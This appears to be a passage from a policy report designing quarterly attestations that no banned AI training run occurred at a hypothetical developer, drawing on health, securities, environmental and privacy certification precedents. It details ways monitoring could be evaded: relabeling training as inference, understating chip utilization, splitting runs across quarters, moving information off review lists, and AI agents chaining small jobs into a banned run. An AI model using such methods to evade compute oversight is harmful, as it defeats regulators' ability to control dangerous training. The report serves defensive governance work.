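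The 10²⁵ threshold is a guess at a workable level. If ordinary record-keeping leaves 5% of chip time unexplained, honest signers could never finish their inquiries, and either the threshold would have to rise or the logging would have to improve. The signer should report the unexplained total every quarter so that the verifying body can notice a developer that always stays just below the threshold.

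A signer who cannot get below the threshold by the deadline should report the gap and leave out the statement that no banned run took place. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether the signer had checked and found nothing or had been unable to find out.

### Empty inquiries and leading questions

A signer can follow every step as a formality and learn nothing. In the cost example from the previous section, a full inquiry costs the signer 3 units on average, including the expected cost of finding a run. If a token inquiry costs 0.2 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding the run, its average cost is 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.4. If auditors check only that the signer sent the questions and filed the replies, a token inquiry passes, and no penalty makes the full inquiry cheaper. If they audit 10% of signers and can recognize a token inquiry, a penalty above 26 is enough.

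Asking for numbers makes it easier to tell careful answers from rote ones. A team lead can write "nothing to report" without thinking, but 60 sets of job totals must be consistent with the fleet's capacity, and every loan of chips should appear in two people's answers. The verifying body could also add one new question each quarter so that team leads couldn't reuse their last reply. To test the procedures, as Pennsylvania requires, the signer could pick a few jobs at random and check whether the log agrees with the team lead's answer. Choosing which records to check against needs separate rules.

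The wording of the questions matters as much as the number of people who answer them. A team lead who is asked "Can you confirm that your team did nothing unlicensed?" can tell which answer the boss wants, and has to decide what needs a licence. Even the shipyard lawyers' list mixes open questions with ones that invite a quick yes, such as whether the company had identified all federal requirements. Fixing the wording in the agreement prevents the signer from softening it, although a signer can still hint privately that bad news is unwelcome. The questions should therefore go directly to each person, and the answers should go into the file unedited.

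These steps would not stop a group of team leads who agree to lie and can alter the logs. But in the original example the leads only had to keep quiet, whereas now each of them has to write down false figures that match everybody else's.

### The inquiry clause for the invented developer

The quarterly statement would now read:

> I have completed the inquiry the agreement requires into how this developer's chips were used during the quarter. The work I could not explain totals ____ operations. To my knowledge, no unlicensed training run above 10²⁶ operations took place at this developer during the quarter.

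The agreement would define the inquiry:

> After the quarter ends, and no more than 30 days before signing, the signer must put the agreement's questions in writing to everyone who could assign the developer's chips at any time in the quarter. The developer must give the signer authority to require answers. The signer must compare the answers with one another and with the developer's records, and test the procedures for recording chip use. The signer must follow up any missing, evasive or conflicting answer, any work that nobody will describe, any unlicensed run above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and any other sign of a banned run. The signer may stop when no such sign remains unresolved and the unexplained work totals less than 10²⁵ operations. A signer who cannot reach that point by the deadline must report what remains unknown and omit the final sentence of the statement. The signer must record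 the questions, each person's answer in their own words, every follow-up and its result, and the calculation of the unexplained total. A signer who later learns that the statement was wrong must promptly correct it.

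## Information sources the signer must review

The inquiry clause requires the head of compute to compare colleagues' answers with "the developer's records", but it does not name those records, so a signer could pick the usage report and never look at the electricity bill. A review list in the agreement removes that choice by naming the records and people the signer must consult before signing.

The list also limits what the signer can plead afterwards, because the agreement treats the signer as knowing whatever the listed records show, whether or not they read them. A court no longer has to decide whether a careful person would have opened a particular file. A head of compute who did not open the job log is in the same position as one who read it and signed anyway. The verifying body only has to show that the log was on the list and the run was in the log, without proving what anyone suspected.

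This rule has to cover totals as well as single entries. When twenty teams pool their chips, no single line in the log shows a breach, so the signer must be treated as knowing the total. Signers must also be able to comply. Reading a log of 50,000 jobs at one minute each would take more than 800 hours, so the developer should give the signer a report that groups the jobs by model, along with access to the full log. A signer should not be held responsible for a forged entry that nothing else on the list contradicted.

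### Corporate integrity agreements

The closest precedent comes from American health care. A company that settles a federal fraud case may also sign a corporate integrity agreement with the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). These agreements run for five years, according to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*, and one with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics took effect on 5 November 2026. Named managers certify every year that their departments follow the rules of Medicare and other federal health programmes.

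HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2025) with Patient Choice Laboratories of Indiana comes closest to a review list. The president, chief financial officer, chief operating officer and laboratory director must each certify, and the company has 90 days to write down a process for them to follow. The agreement suggests including reports to review and sub-certifications to obtain from other staff. A manager who cannot certify must explain why in writing, and the board must describe to the inspector general the materials it used for its own yearly resolution.

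The agreement also requires the laboratory director to review the company's Medicare claims every quarter and look for, among other things, doctors who order tests in unusual patterns. The director is one of the four certifiers, so he or she could hardly claim later not to have known about a doctor the review had flagged.

An AI agreement would need to go further in two ways. Patient Choice writes its own process, so it could leave out an unfavorable report. Its managers also still certify "to the best of my knowledge", and no rule treats them as knowing what the reports contain.

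The inspector general has since moved away from the written process. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Modern Nuclear, signed in April, instead has certifiers "draw from sources within their area of responsibility", such as departmental metrics and dealings with employees. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Family Health Care Associates has the same wording. A manager could satisfy this wording with whatever they happened to pick up at work. But the newer text handles bad news better, because managers write any exceptions below the certification and must explain separately only if they still cannot sign.

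The looser wording is surprising, since other parts of the new agreements are stricter. Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026) describes a shift from compliance on paper to verification. For example, companies must track activity logs to confirm that people paid for a service performed it. The agreements do not explain why the managers' process was removed. It may have become a formality, or small companies may have struggled to write one, but these are guesses.

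The inspector general enforces these agreements. Modern Nuclear would owe up to $50,000 for each false certification, and a single one could also lead to its exclusion from federal health programmes for up to five years. Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* reports the case of Oglethorpe, which signed an agreement in 2021. In May 2026 the company, its founder and two executives agreed to pay $32 million over allegations that it had kept Medicare overpayments it knew about. The company and its top three executives also accepted a ten-year exclusion. The agreement did not keep Oglethorpe from facing these allegations, and the case does not show whether a written review process makes certifications more accurate.

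### Seven records for the invented developer

The agreement should specify which sources the head of compute must review, so that the developer cannot choose them. The list below includes a model register and a hotline log. The model register lists every model the developer has trained, any earlier model it started from, and the number of computing operations used to train it. The hotline log records concerns that employees have raised, anonymously or by name.

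| Record | Breach it could show | Who could falsify it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chips that the developer never declared | Data-centre and purchasing staff | Chip makers' shipment records; inspectors' counts |
| Cluster job records | A run above the limit, or many jobs feeding one model | Administrators of the scheduling software | Power readings; re-running part of a job |
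| Power readings | Chips at work while the job records show them idle | Facility staff, for instance with an unmetered generator | The electricity company's bills; sealed meters |
| Cloud and procurement invoices | Rented chips, or purchases missing from the inventory | Finance staff, or a supplier who helps them | The supplier's own accounts |
| Model register | One run split among several model names | Team leads who make the entries | Job records; the stored model files |
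| Incident and hotline logs | A warning that the technical records missed | Compliance staff who omit or reword a report | The employee's own copy; a hotline run by the verifying body |
| Earlier audit findings | A known gap in the records that nobody closed | Managers who mark a fault as repaired | The auditor's copy; a repeat test |

The last column matters most, because someone who can alter one of the developer's files can often alter several. Suppose an administrator deletes the 40,000-chip run from the job records. If each chip and its cooling draw 1 kilowatt, the run uses 40 megawatts for 72 days, or about 69 gigawatt-hours. The electricity company will have billed for that electricity, even though the job records show the chips as idle.

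A cleverer administrator would relabel the training job as inference, the running of a finished model to answer users. The records would then show a use for the chips, so no one would immediately question the bill. Baker and colleagues point out that power readings may only narrow a chip's work down to several possibilities, such as one amount of training or a different amount of inference. They suggest that the developer should then have to produce the results of the one it claims. Inference for paying customers leaves invoices, but a disguised training run would have no matching ones. Inference for the developer's own staff is harder to check, so the signer should ask for samples of the output.

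### Adding up the quarter's work

The inventory and the job records also allow a broader test, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The signer estimates how much work the chips did in total, subtracts the work that known jobs explain, and examines the remainder. For the invented developer the total works out as follows:

- Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The sustained rate used so far, 4 × 10¹⁴, is 40% of that.
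- A 90-day quarter has about 7.8 million seconds, so the 100,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. (The 92 days from July to September give 3.2 × 10²⁶.)
- A banned run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take up about 32% of the quarter's work.

If the signer can explain 90% of a quarter's work, the remaining 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations are less than a third of a banned run. But a developer can save a half-trained model and resume training later, so a banned run could be spread across the unexplained operations of several quarters. Four quarters' remainders total about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for the run to cross the limit in the fourth quarter. The inquiry clause's ceiling of 10²⁵ unexplained operations per quarter would stretch the run to ten quarters but would not prevent it.

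The attestation therefore has to cover running totals. A flat cap on the running total would fail because even an honest developer with slightly untidy records would eventually reach it. The verifying body should instead investigate when the unexplained total reaches 5 × 10²⁵, and restart the count only once it is satisfied. The inquiry clause already requires a closer look at any visible unlicensed run above the same figure. A developer that stayed below both thresholds could combine its visible and hidden work and still fall just short of 10²⁶.

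All of this depends on the 40% utilization figure. Baker and colleagues report that utilization, the share of a chip's capacity doing useful work, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and that about 50% is common in training. Suppose the developer reports 40% and secretly achieves 50%. Its chips then perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in the quarter, of which 7.8 × 10²⁵ go unreported. It could finish a banned run in its second quarter while appearing to account for every hour of chip time.

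One defence the paper considers is to assume that declared jobs ran efficiently. At an assumed 50% efficiency, the declared 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would take only 80% of the chip time, and the developer must account for the other 20%. That exposes the cheat, but it also raises a false alarm about an honest developer whose software really did run at 40%. The paper suggests assuming a rate that developers can reach in practice, and helping slower ones reach it.

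Power readings alone cannot establish how many operations a chip performed, because the energy it uses per operation varies with the kind of work, the cooling and the chip's wear. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but the reading includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip precisely might require redesigned servers. Many chips also run about twice as fast when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. The agreement must also state which operations count, since training software often repeats a calculation to avoid storing the result. The figures here leave out these repeats.

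Because the outside measurement is too rough to enforce a 3% ceiling, the ceiling should apply to chip time without a satisfactory job record, which the signer can count directly. The quarter contains 216 million chip-hours, and at 40% use the ceiling corresponds to about 7 million of them. Chip time with missing records should count in full. If three days of job logs for the whole fleet are lost, that alone leaves just over 10²⁵ operations unexplained. The comparison with power readings would have a wider margin, and the signer would have to ask more questions if a gap fell outside it.

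Running totals also make hidden computing easier to detect when estimates are imprecise. Suppose each quarter's estimate is typically wrong by 5%, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, in a random direction. Over four quarters the errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the total only doubles, to 3.1 × 10²⁵. Hidden use of 10% of each quarter's operations grows fourfold, to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and so rises from twice the typical error to four times. Errors in the same direction every quarter, such as those from a wrong assumption about efficiency, would not cancel.

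Baker and colleagues conclude that measurements from outside the chip suit an agreement that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing. They expect such a share to become harder to tolerate, since each level of AI capability needs less computing as methods improve. The fixed numbers in the clause would need regular revision for the same reason.

### Information that moves off the list

Once people know which records the signer must read, they can keep inconvenient facts out of those records. A team can describe its jobs in a chat channel and leave the log entry blank. A subsidiary can rent the chips, so the invoice never reaches the developer's finance department. A manager can ask staff to raise worries in person. The list would then leave the signer safer than before, because he or she could point to seven records that show no problem.

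The attestation should define records by their purpose, so that "cluster job records" means any record of what the chips did, whatever the developer calls it and whoever keeps it. The new health agreements take this approach to employees' warnings. HHS OIG requires Modern Nuclear to log every disclosure within three days of the compliance programme receiving it, by whatever route. Arnold & Porter says companies should now track reports such as emails and managers' referrals as well as hotline complaints.

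The agreement also needs a catch-all for information that its other provisions miss, and US air permits offer an example. EPA's *Amendments to Compliance Certification Content Requirements* (2014) recounts how the agency added a sentence to the rules for the annual compliance certification in 1997. It required the plant's owner or operator to identify, if necessary, "any other material information" whose omission would make the certification false. This included information beyond the required monitoring. If a plant's official monitor read normal but an engineer's own test found excess emissions, the certification had to address the test.

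In June 2003 EPA amended the same paragraph for another reason and deleted the sentence by mistake. In 2005 its inspector general recommended restoring the sentence, which EPA proposed to do in 2013 and did in July 2014. In the meantime, EPA still instructed companies on its certification form to consider "all available information or knowledge", and several permits included the deleted sentence.

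When EPA asked for comments, one commenter said they had assumed the deletion was deliberate. A government agency called the sentence redundant, and an industry commenter predicted that it would cause confusion. EPA answered that the Clean Air Act already made it a crime to knowingly omit material information, and that companies should see the duty in the rules as well. An AI agreement would have no such statute behind it, so if an editor dropped its catch-all, the duty might disappear. It would therefore be prudent to print the catch-all on the form the signer signs.

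The industry commenter raised a valid concern about confusion, which defining "material" can reduce. Information could count as material if it would lead a reasonable inspector to doubt the statement or ask for more evidence.

The air rule's more serious weakness is that it depends on what the signer knows. EPA explained in 1997 that the sentence covered information *known* to the owner or operator, and the Act punishes only knowing omissions. Used alone, a catch-all like this again lets signers benefit from not finding out. It works better with the broad definition of knowledge already in the clause. The signer would then be strictly responsible for the seven records, and responsible for anything else only if a careful inquiry would have found it.

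### Work that no person saw

Asking colleagues about a training run works only if somebody remembers it. According to Baker et al., the people likely to know about an undeclared run on a known cluster include the researchers and engineers who contributed to it, the officials who ordered it, anyone who deceived the monitoring equipment, and the staff who manage the cluster. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now write training code and start runs themselves. If an agent launches a run, there may be no human contributors to ask, and if nobody ordered the run, no officials either.

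A team lead might tell an agent to keep improving a model and give it access to 40,000 chips. The agent then starts 200 jobs of 5 × 10²³ operations, each continuing from the model that the previous job saved. Every job lasts under nine hours and uses half a percent of the permitted total, but after about 72 days the chain reaches that total of 10²⁶ operations. The team lead remembers giving one instruction and may honestly report no large run. A signer who reviews only the biggest jobs will miss it too. The signer could find it in the model register by adding up the operations along the chain, provided that every entry names the model it started from.

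Records of jobs started by AI agents must contain the information an interviewer would otherwise ask for. Each job should have an entry identifying the agent, the person who gave it access to the chips, the instruction it was following, the starting model, and the operations used. The scheduling software should create the entry automatically, and the agent should have no permission to change it. Questioning the agent later is a poor substitute because a new session generally retains nothing from an old job beyond what somebody stored, and the model can produce a plausible explanation that is wrong.

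Naming a person for each agent also prevents a developer from saying that nobody was responsible. That person does not need to have watched every job, but should be able to explain the agent's access and the instruction it was given. If no one can explain them, the work counts as unexplained.

Few signers would read 50,000 job entries if a model could summarise them, but the summary might leave out the one that matters. The health agreements have begun to deal with this. HHS OIG requires Modern Nuclear to state in each annual report whether it used generative AI in its compliance programme or to prepare the report. If it did, it must explain how and confirm that it checked the accuracy of any part of the report that AI helped to draft. The head of compute should make a similar disclosure and compare a random sample of the summary with the original entries. The arithmetic should be done with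 ordinary software that the verifying body can rerun.

### The review clause for the invented developer

The quarterly statement would now read:

> I have completed the inquiry the agreement requires into how this developer's chips were used, and I have reviewed every record on the review list. I could not explain ____ operations of work for the quarter and ____ operations since the verifying body last cleared the running total. I have reported any other material information. To my knowledge, no unlicensed training run at this developer passed 10²⁶ operations during the quarter, counting work done on that run in earlier quarters.

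The agreement would add these terms to the inquiry clause:

The signer must review the chip inventory, cluster job records, power readings, cloud and procurement invoices, model register, incident and hotline logs, and earlier audit findings. Each term covers every record that serves that purpose, whatever its name and whoever holds it. The developer must send these records to the signer within 10 days after the quarter ends, and the signer must compare each one with the independent check that the agreement names for it. The signer counts as knowing what the records show, individually and together, even without having read them. The exception is facts concealed by a falsified record, unless the required comparisons would have revealed them. Chip time with a missing or unsatisfactory job record counts as unexplained work, calculated at the highest rate the chips can sustain. A gap between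 the job records and the power readings that exceeds the agreed margin of error counts as a sign of a banned run. When the running total of unexplained work reaches 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the verifying body must investigate before clearing it. For every job that an AI agent starts, the job record must identify the agent, the person who gave it access, its instruction, the starting model and the operations used. The signer must disclose any use of AI to summarise records or prepare the statement, and must check a random sample of its output against the originals. "Other material information" means any fact within the signer's knowledge, as the agreement defines it, that would lead a reasonable inspector to doubt the statement or seek more evidence.

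## Certifying that steps were taken or that the result holds

The head of compute's statement now contains two kinds of claim. "I have reviewed every record on the review list" is a process certification, a statement that somebody carried out defined steps, whatever the steps found. "No unlicensed training run took place" is an outcome certification, a statement that a result holds. An agreement could ask for either one alone, and the head of compute would then sign one of these sentences:

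An attestation that steps were taken could read: "I put the agreement's questions to everyone who could assign chips, reviewed every record on the review list and followed up every warning sign."

> Outcome: No unlicensed training run above 10²⁶ operations took place at this developer during the quarter.

They are false in different circumstances:

| What happened in the quarter | Process statement | Outcome statement |
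|---|---|---|
| The signer skipped the steps, and there was no banned run | False | True |
| The signer took every step, but forged logs hid a banned run | True | False |
| The signer took every step, found a banned run and kept quiet | True | False |

The verifying body can check a process statement in any quarter. But the statement doesn't include what the signer found, so a signer who discovered a banned run could sign it truthfully.

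The value of certifying that steps were taken also depends on the quality of the steps. Suppose, as before, that the chance of an unreported run is 5%. If a thorough inquiry that would detect nine in ten runs finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If a token inquiry that would detect only one in ten finds nothing, the chance is still about 4.5%. Even a demanding test can mislead. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the prescribed laboratory tests because their software detected the tests and lowered emissions during them, but the cars polluted far more on the road.

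An outcome statement covers what the verifying body cares about, but it doesn't show that anyone checked. It also requires a careful signer to claim more than anyone can know. If each thorough inquiry leaves a 0.5% chance of error, someone who signs every quarter for five years has about a 10% chance of signing at least one false statement.

### Sarbanes-Oxley's two certifications

American chief executives and chief financial officers have signed both kinds of claim since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Two sections of the Act require them to certify their company's financial reports.

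Under Section 302, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the officers certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, and certify that they evaluated them within the previous 90 days. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in them.

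Section 302 limits chosen ignorance by having officers certify that they designed the company's controls so that others in the company would bring them material information. An officer who later says that nobody mentioned the problem casts doubt on that certification. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, extended the idea from the accounts to everything a company must disclose.

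Section 906 is shorter. Zito's *SOX 302 Certifications* says the officers certify that the report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition, and that they face criminal penalties for knowing violations.

The statement an officer signs under section 302 is limited to what the officer knows, so proving it false requires proving what the officer knew. The section 906 statement has no such limit. It is false if the accounts are wrong, and the officer's state of mind matters only when a prosecutor seeks punishment. An AI agreement modeled on section 906 could require a developer to correct a false statement or pay a fine, without proof of what the head of compute knew.

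The Act had modest results in court in its early years. Zito reviewed five years of SEC cases in 2007 and found that the agency pursued false section 302 certifications only alongside fraud or serious accounting irregularities. Two federal appeals courts rejected shareholders' argument that a false certification was by itself a sign of intent to deceive. One held that it was evidence of intent only if the signer had reason to suspect the accounts, for instance because of glaring irregularities. A district court agreed with shareholders that Congress had wanted to end the "head-in-the-sand" defence, but dismissed their case because the law on securities lawsuits still required separate evidence of intent. An AI agreement should therefore state the consequences of a false certification.

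Certifications did not stop executives who were prepared to lie. HealthSouth's finance chief certified accounts he knew were false. Zito concluded that the Act "failed miserably" at Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company whose executives allegedly inflated earnings despite the signatures the Act required.

### Whether certification changed anything

A natural experiment took place just before section 302 came into force. On 27 June 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to certify their recent accounts under oath or explain under oath why they could not. For 688 of the companies the deadline was 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, looked for unusual share-price movements around the dates when those companies certified or failed to, and found none in either group.

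More than 95% of the companies certified, and the rest were bankrupt or already had well-publicised accounting trouble. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

Other researchers found an effect. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that certifying companies' shares rose more than expected on average. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) estimates a gain of 0.85% to 1% for 40 banking groups covered by the same order. The gain was larger for banks that outsiders would find harder to assess, such as those with many information-intensive loans. Analysts' earnings forecasts for the banks also moved closer together over the following year. However, all 40 certified, so Hirtle had no refusals to compare them with. The gains on the day of certification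 were also significant only for banks that signed at least five days early.

None of these studies measured whether companies reported their accounts more honestly. Share prices reflect what investors learned, so if a finance chief quietly corrected a figure in July because they were afraid to certify it in August, the price might not have moved. Sarbanes-Oxley also became law on 30 July, between the order and the deadline, which makes the order's effect harder to isolate.

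*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) looked at the accounts more directly and found that companies that voluntarily included a certification were less likely to manage their earnings upwards. But companies with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so the certification may not have caused the difference.

The main lesson for an AI agreement is that the verifying body learns little from a signature when almost everybody signs and those who don't are already in visible trouble. It would learn more from details that vary between developers, such as the amount of work they could not explain. Hirtle's results give some reason to expect signatures to matter more at AI developers, since outsiders can see little of what they do, but a bank's shareholders and a treaty inspector look for different things.

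### New York's three versions

New York's Department of Financial Services has tried three ways of dividing a certification between steps and results. It began in December 2015 by proposing a rule for the software that banks use to flag possible money laundering and block payments to people under sanctions (Gibson Dunn, 2015). The rule changed between the draft and final texts of the Department's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*.

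The 2015 draft required each bank's chief compliance officer to certify an outcome, namely that the bank's systems complied with all of the rule's requirements. The form included the words "to the best of their knowledge", but the rule allowed criminal penalties for an "incorrect or false" certification, so an officer who signed in good faith could still be prosecuted over an error.

The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents company lawyers, objected in *Proposed Addition of Part 504 to Title 3 NYCRR* (2016) that the draft regulation "demands omniscience". It argued that a compliance officer could be criminally liable if a supplier's code misclassified some transactions. The American Bankers Association also complained of liability for actions outside the officer's control, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges New York to Drop Proposed AML Regulation* (2016).

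The company lawyers' complaint was fair, but their remedy would have weakened the certification too much. They suggested that officers certify only that the systems were appropriately designed to comply. At the invented developer, the head of compute could then truthfully certify that the logging system was well designed, even if the administrators had switched it off.

The final rule, issued in June 2016, combined the two kinds of claim. Either the board or senior officers certify that:

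- they have reviewed the documents, reports and opinions necessary for the certification;
- they have taken "all steps necessary to confirm" that the bank's systems comply;
- to the best of their knowledge, the systems comply.

Robert Rowe of the American Bankers Association told Reuters that boards could now say they had compliance processes in place and "as far as we know, we are" compliant (Dilts, *New York banking rule puts boards on the hook to fight illicit financing*). Karp, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016), in *The New York Banking Regulator's New AML and Sanctions Rule*, note that the regulator also dropped the sentence about criminal penalties and kept only a general reference to its existing powers.

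The final version, though softer, is stricter than the draft in one respect, because it applies the knowledge qualifier only to the result. The draft had applied it to the whole form, including the officer's claim to have reviewed the systems. The change is sensible because people know what they themselves have reviewed.

The phrase "all steps necessary to confirm" works less well. If the systems turn out not to comply, a prosecutor can argue that the signer must have missed a necessary step, which turns a claim about the steps taken back into a claim about the result. A bank can answer that it took every step that seemed necessary at the time. The inquiry clause for the head of compute avoids this argument by listing the steps.

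The regulator also removed a safeguard against deliberate ignorance. The draft would have barred banks from adjusting their software to avoid filing reports of suspicious activity, or because they had too few staff to review the alerts. The final rule instead requires a bank that identifies a serious weakness to document it and the planned repairs. An administrator at an AI developer could similarly avoid reports by raising the size at which the scheduling software flags a job. The signer should have to report any such change.

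The third version concerns cybersecurity. Since 2018 New York had required financial firms to certify each year that they complied with its cybersecurity rules, and the form gave them no way to report that they had not. The New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) lets a firm certify that it "materially complied" during the previous calendar year, based on records sufficient to demonstrate it. Otherwise the firm must file an acknowledgement that identifies every section it materially failed to follow, describes the nature and extent of each failure, and gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are complete. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security both sign. BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?* gives 15 April 2024 as the first deadline for the new filings.

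The certification has no knowledge qualifier. New York could demand this more fairly in 2023 because a signer who doubts the result can now file something truthful. The word "materially" also allows for small faults, though the firm judges which ones are small.

Two features would need to change for an AI agreement. First, a firm with one serious gap has to choose the acknowledgement for the whole year. A list attached to an ordinary certification would separate the gap from everything that worked. Second, an acknowledgement admits a violation, since the rule counts a material failure lasting 24 hours as one. The regulator must consider good faith and cooperation when it sets a penalty, but it promises no particular reduction. The head of compute would want to know in advance that listing a breach brings a smaller penalty than hiding it.

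### Executives who sign at technology companies

The closest precedent among large technology companies is Facebook's privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) resolved claims that the company had broken an earlier privacy order. According to the FTC's majority statement (2019), Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must certify every quarter that Facebook complies with the required privacy programme, and every year that it complies with the order as a whole. False certifications expose them to personal civil and criminal penalties.

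Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify independently. According to the FTC, only a privacy committee of the board can remove the compliance officers, so Zuckerberg cannot dismiss one who refuses to sign. The same protection would help a head of compute whose chief executive is pressing for a signature.

The FTC records that a court entered the order in April 2020. According to the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*, the agency later investigated the company again and required it to show why the privacy restrictions should not change. This shows that the FTC did not treat the signed certifications as settling the matter, though it does not prove that any of them were false.

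California has extended executive certification to many more companies. Since 1 January 2026, its new privacy regulations have required companies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, and some must also commission cybersecurity audits. Kelley Kronenberg's *Executives to Face Perjury Charges for Company Data Practices* explains that an executive must certify the filings under penalty of perjury. The first filings are due on 1 April 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how executives will behave.

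The signer must belong to the executive management team, be directly responsible for the assessment or audit, and know enough about it to provide accurate information. These requirements are a good defence against a developer that picks a signer who isn't involved in the work and keeps them uninvolved. An AI agreement could include the same requirements.

The audit certification also shows the problem with unqualified claims about other people. The executive must certify that the business made no attempt to influence the auditor. Executives know whether they themselves tried to, but at a large company they cannot know what every employee said in an interview.

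Kelley Kronenberg, a law firm that sells advice on the rules, warns that negligence alone could amount to perjury. California's Penal Code is narrower. It requires a wilful statement that the signer knows to be false, but it treats an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An honest executive would therefore be safer stating a belief and the grounds for it than asserting that the result holds.

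### A statement in three parts

The head of compute should claim as much as he or she can know about each subject, and no more. The claim that the steps were taken needs no qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", because the head of compute knows whether he or she sent the questions and compared the invoices with the chip inventory, and can delay signing until the work is finished.

The signer should certify the result by stating a belief formed after the inquiry. "I believe that no banned run took place" is a slightly stronger statement than "to my knowledge, no banned run took place". A manager with strong suspicions but no proof might honestly sign the statement about knowledge, but could not honestly sign the one about belief. The agreement should also keep its broad definition of knowledge.

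The signer should list anything they cannot confirm in an exception schedule, which is attached to the attestation and records known breaches, doubts and facts the signer could not establish. The schedule also makes it easier for signers to accept making an unqualified claim about the steps taken. If one former team lead never answers, the head of compute can list the missing reply instead of choosing between a false statement and no statement. Listing a skipped step should not excuse it, because a signer could then do nothing, report that truthfully and be excused.

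The developer, as an organisation, should separately state without qualification that the result holds, much as the seller does in a merger. If forged logs hid a banned run from a careful signer, only the developer would be penalised. The signer would be penalised too if they had found the run and kept quiet.

### Exceptions that list everything

A signer could make the exception schedule useless by filling it with standard warnings. "Some job records may be incomplete" is true at any large developer in any quarter. If every schedule included that sentence, it would seem to excuse almost any later discovery, and inspectors would soon stop reading the schedules. A cautious lawyer would recommend such warnings because they carry no risk for the signer, whose career might end over a missing exception.

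The answer is to give vague exceptions no legal effect. New York's acknowledgement already requires the section, the nature and extent of the failure, and a timetable. An entry in the head of compute's schedule could be just as specific:

> Job records are missing for 2,400 chips from 3 to 9 August. The chips could have performed up to 5.8 × 10²³ operations in that time. Power readings show them running normally. By 15 November, the scheduling administrators will recover the records or report that they cannot.

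An inspector can check the chips, dates and power readings, and can ask in November what happened. The entry also limits what the signer can later claim to have disclosed, because it would not cover a run on other chips in September.

A determined developer could still hide one important entry among hundreds of specific but trivial ones. The ceiling on unexplained work makes this harder. Seventeen entries the size of the example come to just under 10²⁵ operations, and an eighteenth would take the total over the ceiling. The signer would then have to leave out the statement of belief, which would attract the attention the developer hoped to avoid. The ceiling does not help with unquantified doubts, such as those raised by a team lead's evasive answer. For those, the verifying body would have to compare each quarter's schedule with the last and investigate entries that never close.

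Some repetition is harmless. If a data centre's power meter has a known fault and takes a year to replace, the same entry should appear in four quarterly attestations. But the signer should have to report what has changed each quarter, so that readers can tell a continuing repair from a copied sentence.

### The certification clause for the invented developer

The head of compute's quarterly statement would now read:

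> I took every step of the inquiry the agreement requires and reviewed every record on the review list, apart from any omission listed in the exception schedule. The schedule also lists every breach I know of, every doubt I could not resolve, every required fact I could not establish, and any other material information. I could not explain ____ operations of work for the quarter and ____ operations since the verifying body last cleared the running total. After this inquiry, I know of no unlicensed training run at this developer that passed 10²⁶ operations during the quarter, counting work done on that run in earlier quarters. I believe there was none, except as the schedule states.

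The developer would add a statement in its own name:

> Except for runs reported in the exception schedule, no unlicensed training run at this developer passed 10²⁶ operations during the quarter, counting that run's operations in earlier quarters.

The agreement would add these terms:

The signer must manage the developer's chips and know enough about their use to answer the verifying body's questions. A false claim about the steps is a breach even if no banned run took place, and listing an omitted step does not excuse the omission. The developer's statement is false if an unreported banned run took place, even if nobody knew about it. Each entry in the exception schedule must identify the chips, jobs, dates and people concerned, where applicable, and the largest number of operations that could be involved. It must also state what the signer did to establish the facts, who will resolve the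 matter, and by when. An entry too vague for an inspector to check has no effect. If an entry stays open for a second quarter, the signer must report what has changed and the verifying body must examine it. The schedule must also list any change that made the developer's records capture less or its software flag fewer jobs. A signer who must report unexplained work above the agreement's ceiling must still omit the final paragraph of the personal statement.

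## Evidence that must be kept

The head of compute's statement now begins "I took every step of the inquiry the agreement requires". Suppose inspectors find a banned run three years after the statement was signed. The signer insists that all 60 team leads received the questions and that nobody mentioned the run. One team lead remembers only a phone call, two have left the company, and the scheduling software has overwritten its old logs. To judge the claim, the verifying body needs to know what the signer asked, read and heard on particular dates, and it cannot learn that from people's memories.

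Without records from the time, a signer's false claim about their inquiry is almost as hard to disprove as a false claim about what they knew. In the earlier cost example, a penalty above 30 made asking worthwhile. If poor records let auditors recognise only one skipped inquiry in five, the penalty has to exceed 150. Good records also let an honest signer show years later that colleagues hid the run from a proper search.

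### What the file contains

The evidence file holds the records that show how the signer carried out the inquiry. At the invented developer it would contain:

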